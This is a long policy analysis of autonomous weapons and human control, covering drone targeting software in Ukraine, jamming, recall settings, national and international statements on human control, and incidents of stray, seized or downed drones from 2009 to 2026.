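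Russia had similar problems with its Lancet-3 loitering munition. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, a legitimate target its operator had chosen. At the last moment, the software steered it into a pile of debris instead. The same error in a town might harm bystanders, though this one did not.

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. By 2026 Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, called automatic target recognition and navigation assistance "already routine" in Ukraine. They give no new hit rates, and no comparable study from 2026 appears to be public. The software has probably improved since the interviews, though so have the enemy's camouflage and decoys.

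### Does jamming make weapons more autonomous?

Many writers on drones think that jamming encourages attackers to use drones that can operate without a person, which is what most worries critics of autonomous weapons. Jamming stops an attack by cutting the drone off from its operator, so it achieves little against a drone that can manage alone.

Jamming creates an incentive to use autonomous drones even when they are less accurate than piloted drones with a working link. Suppose a piloted drone hits its target on 40 percent of flights when the link holds and never when it fails, while a drone that completes the attack by itself hits on 30 percent of flights either way. The piloted drone does better without jamming, but the autonomous drone does better once jamming cuts the link on more than a quarter of flights, and its advantage grows as jamming improves.

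There is good evidence for the argument that weapons need autonomy because their communications can fail. Stepanenko reports that Ukraine developed machine vision partly because its drones were losing signal before reaching their targets. Horowitz says the war demonstrated that AI-enabled weapons were necessary because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. He adds that the US military is preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, which makes autonomous weapons increasingly critical. According to the Congressional Research Service, the expected advantage of such weapons is that they can operate when communications are degraded or blocked.

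But jamming can also lead armies to keep the pilot and replace the radio link. Both armies in Ukraine did this when machine vision proved unreliable in 2024 and early 2025, concentrating on fibre-optic drones, which a pilot controls through a cable. In the example above, a fibre-optic drone would hit on 40 percent of flights however strong the jamming, so it would outperform the autonomous drone anywhere its cable could reach.

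That advantage may not last. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, describes AI targeting as the next phase after fibre and reports that countermeasures to the cables are already in development. A cable also cannot reach a target 300 kilometres away.

Jamming can give an attacker a reason to automate the end of an attack without giving a reason to automate the choice of target. If a jammer protects the last 300 metres around a tank, the attacker has a reason to automate those 300 metres, but the pilot can still find the tank and approve the strike from outside the jammed area. Automated target selection helps the attacker only if the link fails before anyone has found a target and the commander does not know where the targets are. A refinery does not move, so a drone sent to attack one needs good navigation but does not need to select a target. A drone sent to attack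 mobile air-defence launchers far behind the front may need to, because the launchers move and the link may fail before anyone finds them.

The systems that reportedly choose their own targets mostly fit this pattern. The Russian drone that Stepanenko describes flies up to 80 kilometres, or more than 100 with a petrol engine. Fedorov said that Ukraine's mothership can autonomously find and strike targets including aircraft and air defences at up to 300 kilometres. A link is hard to maintain at these distances even without jamming. Long-range jamming could create the same incentive for autonomy closer to the front by covering the whole area a drone searches.

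Armies also want autonomy for reasons unrelated to jamming. Bondar reports signal delays of two to three seconds between pilot and drone. A vehicle travelling at 80 kilometres an hour moves 44 to 67 metres in that time, so onboard software has an advantage over a remote pilot even when the link is intact. Ukraine is short of soldiers and trained pilots, and its armed forces told CSIS that their central aim is to take people out of direct combat.

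However, that aim does not require software to choose targets. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and first-person-view drones and no infantry. Operators controlled all the machines remotely, so soldiers were out of danger but still in charge of the weapons.

Jamming is therefore a strong reason to automate the end of an attack, but a weaker reason to automate the choice of target. The first may still lead to the second, because a drone that can recognise and follow a tank without its pilot already has much of what it needs to search for one. An army that has bought terminal guidance software might later change a setting or an order to let it select targets.

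### Limits and recall

Where a cable cannot reach, an army can restrict what a disconnected weapon may do. ZIR's software can already fly missions without communications to find and attack targets within a specified zone. The US directive required time limits from the start, and Human Rights Watch welcomed the addition of geographic limits in 2023, although it considers the overall policy inadequate.

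The wider and longer a weapon is allowed to search, the more likely it is to encounter something it should not attack. A weapon that searches a square 2 kilometres wide for ten minutes has few chances to do so. If misleading objects are spread evenly and turn up at a steady rate, a weapon that searches a square 20 kilometres wide for forty minutes is exposed to roughly 400 times as many of them, because it searches 100 times the area for four times as long. Commanders who want a weapon to work without contact will often want the larger square, because they do not know exactly where the target is.

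Geographic limits also depend on navigation, which the enemy may be jamming too. Cameras can partly replace satellites by matching the ground below to stored images or tracking how the ground appears to move. ZIR tested this on a three-mile flight that returned to its starting point without GPS. The result is encouraging, but a short flight over a test range is easier than a long one over snow, water or smoke. If the drone miscalculates its position, it may leave its permitted area without detecting the error.

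A stricter alternative is recall by default, under which a weapon may attack only while it has a working link and otherwise goes home or disarms itself. This keeps the entire decision with a human, including the chance to change it. But it also lets the enemy defeat the weapon just by jamming the link. The owner usually loses only one mission if this happens on a peacetime patrol, but in a war, soldiers who needed the strike may die, and a commander under attack is unlikely to accept the rule for long.

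The setting can vary by mission. A navy could set its drone boats to hold fire and withdraw if they lose contact during a patrol, and let them complete already approved strikes after losing contact only in wartime. This policy would sacrifice fairly little military effectiveness, since the stricter setting would apply mainly when there was little reason to shoot.

An enemy who learns what a weapon is preset to do when it loses contact can exploit that behavior. In his June letter to Hegseth, Gallego warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace after an incident, which gives adversaries a motive to cause one. If the weapon is preset to search for targets and attack them, a jammer could trigger an unsupervised attack near a base or an ally's border. If it is preset to return home, jamming only ends the mission, though an enemy who also spoofs its navigation may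 be able to choose where it goes.

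## What do governments say in peacetime about human control?

Governments seldom disclose what a particular weapon will do when it loses contact with its operators. Instead, they publish general statements about human control, which tend to sound alike. Most promise some human role but use a word like "appropriate", as the Pentagon does, to avoid specifying how large that role must be.

### Britain's two documents

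Britain has published more on this than most governments. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time, or setting its limits beforehand and leaving it to work within them. The ministry argues that constant supervision can be a needless handicap, for example when a ship is defending itself against hypersonic missiles.

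An annex adds that Britain has no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and does not intend to develop any. The term covers only weapons that attack without what the ministry considers context-appropriate human involvement, and setting limits beforehand can count as involvement. If a British unit released a munition like the Israeli Harpy over an area where only enemy radars were transmitting, the Pentagon would call the munition autonomous. The ministry could reply that officers had controlled it by choosing the area, the time and the type of target.

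*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, sets out the ministry's more detailed rules. They are based on "meaningful human control", which the ministry again expects people to exercise by being involved in ways that suit the context. The rules cover most military AI, from personnel software to autonomous vehicles, with special attention to AI in weapons. Projects with the most serious ethical risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

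Two of the requirements are particularly relevant to control modes. If a system has several modes or levels of autonomy, the project team must assess how each one affects people. The team must also set out where humans are involved, and who is accountable, for every agreed context of use. The ministry should therefore hold much of the information a foreign commander would want about a British uncrewed weapon.

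The ministry does not promise to publish such files, and it declines to list which systems comply, arguing that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does. That is reasonable, since the same munition might be acceptable over open sea and unacceptable near a port, but it leaves outsiders without examples of compliant systems. Current practice may also fall short of the rules. In a cover note, the ministry calls them in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

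### NATO, France and the 42 states

NATO's principles, which the allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, are broader still. They apply to all military AI, from supply forecasts to attack drones. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, as quoted in The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, but do not require a person to approve a strike.

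France separates weapons it rejects from weapons it would regulate. In 2021 the French armed forces ministry's ethics committee opposed fully autonomous lethal weapons, roughly meaning those that could change their own rules of operation outside any framework set by commanders. It accepted "partially autonomous" weapons under certain conditions. A drone that searches a fixed area for tanks does not rewrite its rules, so it could count as partially autonomous even if nobody approves each attack. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European states submitted a joint paper, which UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, covers in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

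In September 2025 Brazil delivered a joint statement at UN talks in Geneva for 42 states, including France and Germany. Of the 42, 39 were parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and three were observers. *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) notes growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Cove reports that the states advocated "meaningful human control", but that phrase does not appear in the statement. The main message was that a draft text was ready to serve as a basis for negotiations. The draft would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of others.

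The 42 states said what they were willing to negotiate but promised nothing about weapons they already own. Their statement is useful to a diplomat but not to a ship's captain watching a French drone. A written version of it that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted in November had the support of 42 parties and two observers. By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

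Britain did not join the 2025 statement, although it has repeatedly called the convention its preferred forum, as the campaign group Article 36 points out in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. A government's choice of phrase is a poor guide to how strict it is, because Britain uses "meaningful human control" in its own rules but stayed out of the statement, while the states that supposedly demanded the phrase chose other words.

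### China's five characteristics

China gave its most specific definition in 2022, in a *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* for the Geneva talks. It proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five characteristics:

- it carries a lethal payload;
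- no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, setting or target;
- it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

The *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes the five criteria as a package, so the ban would cover only weapons that meet all five. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, since a machine that attacks regardless of target would endanger its owner's troops. The ban would not cover a weapon with a working off switch, or one whose software does not learn in the field. It probably would not cover Russia's V2U drone either, which reportedly finds and attacks targets without an operator, because the drone presumably looks for particular kinds of target.

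China's standard for acceptable weapons is much stricter. These weapons must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them "at any time". Taken literally, a munition that continues its attack after losing its link would not meet this standard. But it would not be unacceptable either, unless it also had the other characteristics of unacceptable weapons. China left these intermediate cases open and proposed that each country choose its own measures for regulating acceptable weapons.

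In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for keeping "all relevant weapons systems" under human control, without explaining which systems are relevant. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* translates the Chinese as "under human control at all times", but the official English text omits "at all times". Those words would make the sentence much harder to reconcile with a weapon that works out of contact. In a paper for the Geneva talks the same month, China (2025) did not mention human control of weapons.

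### Russia and Israel

Russia has promised less. Its diplomats accept that people should control weapons, but they argue that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide what form the control takes. In 2019 they proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons as uncrewed systems, other than ordnance, that work without any operator. The V2U drone destroys itself on impact, so it is arguably ordnance and might not count as an autonomous weapon under this definition, regardless of what its software does. Minor (2025), in *Code and Conflict*, puts Russia and the United States among the minority of states that either reject the emerging agreement on human control or do not want to make it binding.

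Israel's delegates have said in Geneva that human judgement will remain part of the process throughout a weapon's life. Israel's most detailed public statement on a particular system came in wartime, in response to an accusation. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israeli forces in Gaza had relied heavily on Lavender, an AI system that produced lists of people to target, and that officers sometimes approved a name in about 20 seconds. According to The Cove, the Israel Defense Forces replied that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources, "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it."

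Lavender is not an uncrewed weapon, but the exchange illustrates how little a promise of human involvement reveals about what the person does. In both accounts a person approves the target, but the accounts differ on how much that person did. A general statement that software only assists analysts cannot resolve this difference. To resolve it, the military would need to release its approval procedures and records of how officers followed them.

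### Declarations with many signatures

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and opened a revised version to other governments that November. By November 2024, the State Department counted 58 endorsing states, not including China or Russia. The endorsing states agree, among other things, that people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and it does not oblige states to disclose which of their weapons have this capability or whether it still works after the communications link fails.

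The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that more than 50 countries endorsed the final document of the 2023 summit in The Hague, including the United States and China, and that more than 60 endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China.

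At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present initially signed the declaration, not including the United States or China. By July, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 signatories, including Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Pakistan and Ukraine, but not Russia, India or Israel.

Poland and the three Baltic states are also missing, although they have good reason to worry about Russian drones. Attendees blamed some of the reluctance on tension between the United States and its European allies, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. The low total may therefore reflect relations with Washington more than attitudes to human control.

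The 45 states affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command. They also favour sharing information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", as Dawn quotes the document. A state could share everything about its oversight committees and review procedures and still keep the control mode of every drone secret.

### What a foreign captain could learn

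Suppose a Russian frigate captain who has read both British documents sees an armed British drone boat approaching in the Baltic. The captain knows that people are involved in some "context-appropriate" way. That could mean an officer in Portsmouth is watching the frigate on a screen and must approve any shot. It could also mean the officer set limits the day before and the boat may now fire by itself at any target within those limits. The documents are consistent with both, and they don't cover what happens if the frigate jams the boat's communications link.

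The captain would have the same problem with a boat from any other country discussed here. The public standards set out what a government considers acceptable across all its weapons, but the captain needs to know how one boat is operating that afternoon. Even with a full description of the boat's modes, the captain would not know which one its crew had switched on.

### Why governments stay vague

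One reason to keep policy vague is to preserve freedom of action. The UK Ministry of Defence wants its policy to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI and prefers to settle the degree of autonomy case by case. If it promised live supervision of every weapon, a commander whose link was jammed would have to abandon the mission or break the promise. A precise rule could also become outdated, and the ministry warns that agreed technical definitions of autonomy might become redundant as technology develops.

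Governments also want to conceal what their weapons can do. The ministry promises as much transparency as security permits, but some details about control, such as whether a munition disarms itself when it loses its link, also reveal weaknesses. The number of weapons each operator supervises could be just as useful to an enemy, since it suggests how many simultaneous decisions would overwhelm the operator.

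Secrecy can also support deterrence. An attacker that doesn't know whether jamming will stop a swarm has to prepare for jamming to fail. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) links China's habits to its long history as the weaker nuclear power. It cites the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, who describes a tradition of arms control that favours military modernisation and secrecy over reassurance. Wu's argument concerns nuclear relationships, so it may apply less well to drones, where China is hardly the weaker party.

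Governments probably also keep their commitments vague to limit legal exposure, though they have little reason to admit it. If a state had promised human approval for every strike and one of its drones hit a bus while out of contact, investigators could measure its conduct against that promise. This would be much harder if the promise relied on a word like "appropriate".

These reasons do not justify silence on every question. Secrecy is a strong reason not to disclose how a munition behaves under jamming in wartime, but a much weaker reason to withhold a simple rule about peacetime patrols, such as whether a drone boat needs a person's approval to fire. A navy could publish that rule without revealing its radio frequencies or wartime settings.

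### The case for saying more

In a House of Lords debate in April 2024, one speaker argued that autonomous weapons need democratic endorsement, and that this requires better public understanding and a larger role for Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The Ministry of Defence partly agrees, warning that losing public consent could undermine its ability to operate. But Parliament can hardly endorse a particular use of autonomy if it knows only the general principle.

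Allies also need more detail, because two governments can both endorse human responsibility and still expect different things of the person who approves a strike. The Cove describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner country's AI. The commander asks a legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Australia's published doctrine does not settle this.

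Greater openness could also reduce the risk of misreading a rival. Minor warns that a lack of regulation could lead to unwanted escalation if states find each other's behaviour less predictable. If a government's drone strays across a border, it helps if the other side already knows that such drones cannot attack without approval, because explaining this for the first time after the incident would look like an excuse.

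### Nuclear weapons are the exception

Governments have been much more specific about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the pledge beyond the launch order, presumably to at least some of the warning and analysis leaders would rely on.

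China made a narrower commitment on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. Both affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement in The Star's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had never said this before. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that two months earlier, China had refused to sign the Seoul summit's document, which included a similar principle.

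The Lima wording covers the decision but not the information it is based on. Even if software detected an apparent attack, estimated its size and recommended a response, a president with a few minutes to choose would still be making the decision. Russia has made no comparable pledge.

Governments can promise human control over nuclear weapons more easily than over drones. Leaders want to keep the nuclear decision for themselves, and most would gain little by delegating it to a machine. They can also make the pledge without revealing how a particular missile works. But a drone force that expects jamming has a strong military reason to let software finish an attack.

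Even so, nuclear-armed states have been reluctant to accept the principle in wider agreements. The United States included it in the first version of its political declaration in February 2023, but not in the version that other states endorsed. A REAIM commission recommended a legally binding agreement on human control of nuclear use, but this was not included in the A Coruña document. RSIS adds that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear risks. It thinks these states do not want others to impose conditions on their arsenals, which would explain why three of them made the pledge in 2022 but did not support the resolution.

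At the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the first draft of the final document also referred to human control over nuclear weapons, but a later draft omitted the reference, according to the United Nations. An opinion article in InDepthNews blames Russia for blocking language on AI and nuclear command. The conference ended without an agreed document. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, nevertheless suggests that it may be easier to reach agreement on AI in the nuclear domain than on other questions about AI or nuclear weapons.

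The newest commitment could cover much more than nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by "SI". "SI" apparently means superintelligence, so he may not have had a drone's recognition software in mind.

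Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that the understanding covers major military strikes and that neither government has explained how it will work. Much depends on what it means for a person to be "involved". If a person must approve each target, both countries would have to give up weapons that choose their own targets, but if a person only has to launch the weapon, the crew of a Harpy would already comply.

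## What did states say and do when uncrewed systems strayed, were seized or were shot down?

General policies can leave a foreign captain unsure who or what is controlling a drone, but a government can say more after an incident. It could announce that the drone had lost its link, that a person had been flying it throughout, or that it could not fire without approval. Governments have had many chances to do so since 2009. Four questions help to compare these incidents: whether anything disrupted the link or the navigation, whether either side said publicly who or what was in control, how the other side responded, and how the incident ended.

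### Drones that stopped answering

On 13 September 2009, an American crew lost its satellite link to an armed MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted aircraft, over Afghanistan. The Reaper flew on towards Tajikistan. An American F-15E fired a missile that destroyed the Reaper's engine, and when the crew regained contact shortly afterwards, they steered it into a mountainside. The US Air Force said publicly that it had lost "positive control" and had acted because the drone was about to leave Afghan airspace. The drone never reached Tajikistan, so the Air Force did not have to explain its arrival to the Tajik government.

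In December 2017, an Indian drone crossed the disputed border with China near Sikkim, according to Woodhams and Borrie's 2018 UNIDIR paper, *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis*. Indian and Chinese troops had faced each other at nearby Doklam a few months earlier. China protested that India had "invaded" its airspace. India said that a technical failure had caused the loss of control, and that its border guards had immediately alerted their Chinese counterparts. The two governments settled the matter through diplomacy. This is the clearest case of a state telling a rival, in a tense period, that nobody was in control of its aircraft. But the drone was unarmed and had already crashed, so China risked little by letting the matter drop.

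A state can truthfully say it lost control of a drone and still mislead others about what the drone was doing. In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 stealth surveillance drone. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan said operators had lost control of an unarmed aircraft during a mission over western Afghanistan. American officials later told reporters that the CIA had been using it to spy on Iran. Iran said its electronic-warfare unit had taken over the drone and brought it down, which the United States disputed. President Obama asked for it back, and Iran refused.

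Iran made a similar claim in November 2026, when its Revolutionary Guard navy said it had taken control of an American MQM-170 drone and landed it intact near Qeshm Island, according to EconoTimes' *Iranian Army Reports MQ-1 Downing Near the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). A takeover would be humiliating for the drone's owner, but capturing a drone intact does not prove a takeover, since a drone that has lost its link may also land in one piece.

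On 9 April 2026, during the war with Iran, a US Navy MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone, may have broadcast that it had lost its link. It descended from 52,000 feet over the Persian Gulf and vanished from flight-tracking websites at 9,500 feet. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Confirms MQ-4C Triton Crash* (2026) reports that its transponder, the radio that identifies an aircraft to others, first sent code 7400, which means the remote pilot has lost the link. The transponder then reportedly switched to 7700, the code for a general emergency. The War Zone's *Navy MQ-4C Triton's Fate Unknown After Disappearing From Flight Tracking* (2026) treats the 7700 code as established but calls the reports of 7400 unconfirmed.

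If the Triton did send 7400, anyone with a suitable receiver could have learned from the code that nobody was steering it, but not what it would do next. That mattered because the aircraft seemed to be heading for Iran in the last part of its descent. Five days later, the Navy published a one-line notice that an MQ-4C had crashed, but withheld the location. The Navy and US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, declined to give Breaking Defense further details. The cause is unknown, though The Aviationist considers equipment failure more likely than jamming.

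### Arguments about place and purpose

When one state deliberately seized or attacked another's drone, the two sides seldom argued about how it was controlled. On 15 December 2016, a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider, a slow research drone, from the South China Sea while the US survey ship Bowditch was nearby to recover it. The Chinese crew ignored American radio demands to return it. China's defence ministry said its sailors had found an unidentified device and removed it to protect shipping, but the crew very likely knew what it was because the Bowditch was calling them by radio. China returned the glider five days later.

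In August 2022, drones from China repeatedly flew over islands held by Taiwan. Asked about them, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that Chinese drones were flying over Chinese territory. Taiwan's forces fired warning shots and, on 1 September, shot down a small civilian drone near Kinmen, a few kilometres from the mainland. Neither government emphasised who was flying it. The spokesman implied that Beijing thought the drones were entitled to be there, but did not say whether soldiers or hobbyists were flying them.

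Russia and the United States gave conflicting accounts of how an American Reaper drone crashed in the Black Sea on 14 March 2023. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, says that a Russian aircraft interfered with the drone and finally collided with it. Russia denied any contact and said that the Reaper had manoeuvred sharply and gone into "uncontrolled flight". Russia was claiming that another state's drone was out of control to avoid blame for the crash. The United States responded with video from the Reaper's camera, which showed a Russian fighter dumping fuel as it approached and, after the picture had cut out for about a minute, the drone's bent propeller. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day, and American surveillance flights continued.

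The footage helped because a person watching through a link had been recording it. A drone that had lost its link might have left no such evidence unless somebody recovered the aircraft from the sea.

### When one shoot-down led to more

Israel responded far more forcefully when an Iranian drone entered its airspace from Syria in February 2018. It shot the drone down, then attacked the Iranian site in Syria that it believed had launched and controlled the drone. Woodhams and Borrie note that Israel lost an F-16 in the raids, apparently to a Syrian missile, and call the raids a significant escalation of Israel's involvement in Syria. Iran dismissed Israel's account. Nobody reported a lost link, and Israel treated the drone's operators as responsible for the flight.

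On 20 June 2019, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an American RQ-4A Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered Iranian airspace and ignored warnings, while the United States said it was over international waters. Both published maps or coordinates. Neither side suggested that the operators had lost control of the drone.

President Trump raised the question of who controlled the Iranian missile when he told reporters that he found it hard to believe Iran had acted intentionally, and that a general or somebody else had probably made a mistake. The evidence for a mistake was poor, because the Guards' commander had already said that the shooting sent a clear message to America. Still, Trump's suggestion gave both governments a way to step back. He also said that it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard.

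He approved strikes on Iranian radar and missile sites that evening, then called them off. He said he cancelled them ten minutes before they were due to begin, after hearing that about 150 people might die, which he considered disproportionate to the shooting down of an uncrewed drone. Officials later told reporters that the United States had carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers instead. The United States also imposed new sanctions a few days later.

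In 2026 the United States did use force after losing a much cheaper drone. On the last weekend of May, it attacked radar and drone-control sites in Iran, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026). CENTCOM called the strikes "measured and deliberate" and said they were a response to Iranian actions that included shooting down an MQ-1, a smaller relative of the Reaper, over international waters. It did not say how the drone was controlled. Trump said soon afterwards that talks with Iran were continuing "at a rapid pace", according to Michigan Public (2026).

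The two responses differed mainly because an airstrike in 2019 might have started a war, whereas by May 2026 the countries had been at war for three months. Iran's state broadcaster has since claimed many more shootdowns, as in Press TV's *IRGC announces downing of 58th US MQ-9 drone over Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Iran has an obvious interest in a high count, but such losses, one of which nearly led to airstrikes in 2019, still seem to have become fairly routine.

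On 3 February 2026, shortly before the war, an American F-35C shot down an Iranian Shahed drone flying towards the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln in the Arabian Sea. A spokesman quoted by Janes said the drone had "aggressively approached" the ship with "unclear intent", despite American measures to calm the situation. Iran's Tasnim news agency cited a source who said the drone had been on a lawful surveillance flight when its operators lost contact with it. The reason for the lost contact was unknown, according to Arab News' *US shoots down Iranian drone approaching aircraft carrier*, and Iran's mission to the United Nations declined to comment.

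Tasnim's account leaves unclear whether the drone lost contact before the American missile hit it or because of the hit. If the link failed before the hit, the operators could not have responded to any American warning, and what looked like aggression may have been the drone holding its course. Otherwise, someone had flown it towards an American carrier while diplomats were trying to arrange nuclear talks. The American pilot had no way to tell which had happened. If the drone had broadcast a lost-link code, the Navy might still have shot it down, since a disconnected drone can still hit a ship, but it would have had less reason to call the approach aggressive.

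### Poland and the jamming explanation

On the night of 9 September 2025, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. Polish and allied aircraft shot down a few of them. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Russia's defence ministry said it had planned no targets in Poland and offered consultations. The ministry also suggested that Poland was beyond the range of its drones, which would be a reason to doubt that the drones were Russian but would not explain how Russian drones went astray.

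Belarus's chief of general staff, Pavel Muraveiko, said its air defences had tracked drones that lost their way because of jamming, shot some down, and warned Poland and Lithuania about others. According to Beshenkovichi District Executive Committee's *Belarus notifies Poland, Lithuania about incoming drones this night* (2025), an official Belarusian page, he blamed jamming "from both sides". Reuters' *Belarus says it shot down some drones that went astray* (2025) noted that he did not say whose drones they were.

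A Polish general confirmed that the warning had arrived and been useful, but Poland rejected the idea that the incursion was an accident. Prime Minister Donald Tusk called it a provocation. When Trump said it might have been a mistake, Tusk replied that it was not. Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski argued that one or two drones might stray through a malfunction, but not 19. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media also rejected the explanation in *Russian Drones That Hit Poland Were Strays, Belarusian Defense Ministry Says*, and said evidence suggested Russia had been preparing such operations for months.

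Sikorski's argument is strong if drones stray independently of one another. Suppose Russia launched 400 that night, roughly the number Ukraine reported, and each had a 1 percent chance of straying into Poland. On average, four would stray there, and the chance of 19 or more would be less than one in ten million. But jamming can divert many drones at once, so the number alone cannot rule out an accident.

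Poland had other grounds for suspicion. The drones arrived over about seven hours, many of them directly from Belarus, and Russia stood to learn how NATO would respond. The programmed routes would be better evidence, if investigators could recover them from the wrecks. The NATO allies held emergency consultations and started a new air-defence operation along the alliance's eastern edge, but did not attack Russia.

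### The same explanation from Ukraine

In 2026 Ukraine gave much the same explanation to its friends, who mostly accepted it. Ukrainian drones attacking Russian ports and refineries on the Baltic repeatedly crossed into Finland and the Baltic states. One that crashed in Finland on 29 March carried an unexploded warhead, according to *Finnish police say stray Ukrainian drone carried warhead* (Inayatullah, 2026). A Ukrainian spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, apologised the next day. He said that Ukraine had directed no drone towards Finland "under any circumstances" and that Russian jamming was the most likely cause (*Ukraine apologises to Finland over drone incident*, European Pravda, 2026).

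Estonia has published the most complete count. Its defence minister, Martin Herem, said in December that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered its airspace on 12 days and that six had fallen in Estonia, one after hitting a power-station chimney. According to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), he believes Ukraine did not send them deliberately because it had used thousands of drones against targets in Russia near Estonia during the period, most strays stayed only minutes, and the surviving parts did not contradict Ukraine's account. If Ukraine sent 4,000 drones past Estonia, about 1 percent strayed.

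Besides jamming, Herem listed mistakes in programming routes, technical faults and damage from Russian air defences as possible causes. He said nobody had confirmed why one drone reached Estonia on 11 November after flying over Lithuania and Latvia. His count averages more than three drones on each day with an incursion, which supports the idea that strays come in groups, although 19 or more in one night, as in Poland, would still be unusual.

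Ukraine sometimes makes a stronger claim. After a NATO jet shot down one of its drones over Estonia in May, it accused Russia of taking control of this and other drones and redirecting them towards NATO members (Gayle and Schultz, 2026, *What to make of Ukrainian drones in NATO airspace*). Russia would have had to spoof the drones, not just jam them, to choose where they went, and the debris Herem describes does not seem to settle whether it did.

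### Accepting the cause but not the conduct

A drone's owner may still have been careless even if jamming explains why the drone crossed a border. Finnish police opened an investigation into "grossly negligent endangerment", even though Finland's president, by Ukraine's account, saw the incident in the same way as Zelensky. Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, told Ukraine to keep its routes "as far from the NATO territory as possible", according to Newsday (2026). Planners who choose a route close to a border where they know the enemy jams heavily can expect to lose some drones there.

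Governments also weighed the purpose of the flights. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, told the Financial Times that stray drones were acceptable in return for destroying Russian refineries and military bases, according to BlackSeaNews' *Глава МЗС Естонії*. Poland had no such reason to tolerate Russian drones. The Polish and Estonian reactions probably differed mostly because of who owned the drones and what they were for, and less because of the technical evidence.

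Latvia's government fell in May after a dispute over its handling of stray drones. In October a drone damaged a moving car in Lithuania but did not hurt the person inside. Ukraine apologised again and offered to share information (Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026)). Some of the public warnings that day came late because the military was still working out whether the threat was real. On the night of 10 November, NATO sent up jets after at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states (Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026)).

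Defenders often had to act without knowing whose drone it was. On 8 June, NATO jets shot down an unidentified drone over Latvia, the first they had downed there (Zavadska, 2026, *NATO Fighters Shoot Down Drone Over Latvia Amid Air Alert*). On 27 November, Latvia launched an interceptor drone, which returned without establishing where the intruder came from (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

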